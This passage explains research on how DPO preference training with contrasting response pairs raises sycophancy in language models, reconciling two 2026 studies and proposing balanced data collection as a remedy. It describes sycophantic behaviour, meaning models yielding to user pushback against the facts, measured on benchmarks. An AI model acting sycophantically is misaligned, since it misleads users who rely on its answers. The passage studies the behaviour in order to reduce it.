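where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. A policy that learns this reward becomes more like the first model and less like the second in every respect, including habits that never appear in the training prompts. Blank and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which also points to the contrast between the responses as the cause.

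Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the internal difference between a pair's two responses resembled the change DPO had made to the model. They then removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, but sycophancy stayed about the same. Training on a random 75,000 of the 125,000 delta-learning pairs produced about as much sycophancy as training on all 260,000 pairs, so a filter would probably have to remove a large share of the delta-learning pairs to make a difference. Nobody has tested whether balancing length or formatting would reduce sycophancy, but correcting a few countable features would probably miss the signal, which seems to be spread thinly across the pairs. The experiments covered only DPO and six similar methods, not separate reward models.

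*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It measured sycophancy at every training stage of three open models on three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

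The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Three of the four increases Yang and colleagues found were in Olmo 3, the model with the delta-learning pairs. In Tülu 3, whose pairs were built from many models' responses using a judge, sycophancy on their factual-question test fell from 50.9% to 45.1% during preference training. Blank and colleagues also saw a slight fall for Tülu 3, but when they regenerated its training responses with the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues' closest equivalent to Blank and colleagues' test has users push back up to four times with increasingly strong arguments, and on it Olmo 3's sycophancy rose by only 3.3 points, from 60.5%.

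The practical remedy is to collect chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, as Blank and colleagues recommend. This is easier when a judge picks from a large pool. For an existing dataset, a developer who knows which model wrote each response can put the same questions and challenges to those models and compare the average sycophancy of the chosen and rejected sides before training.
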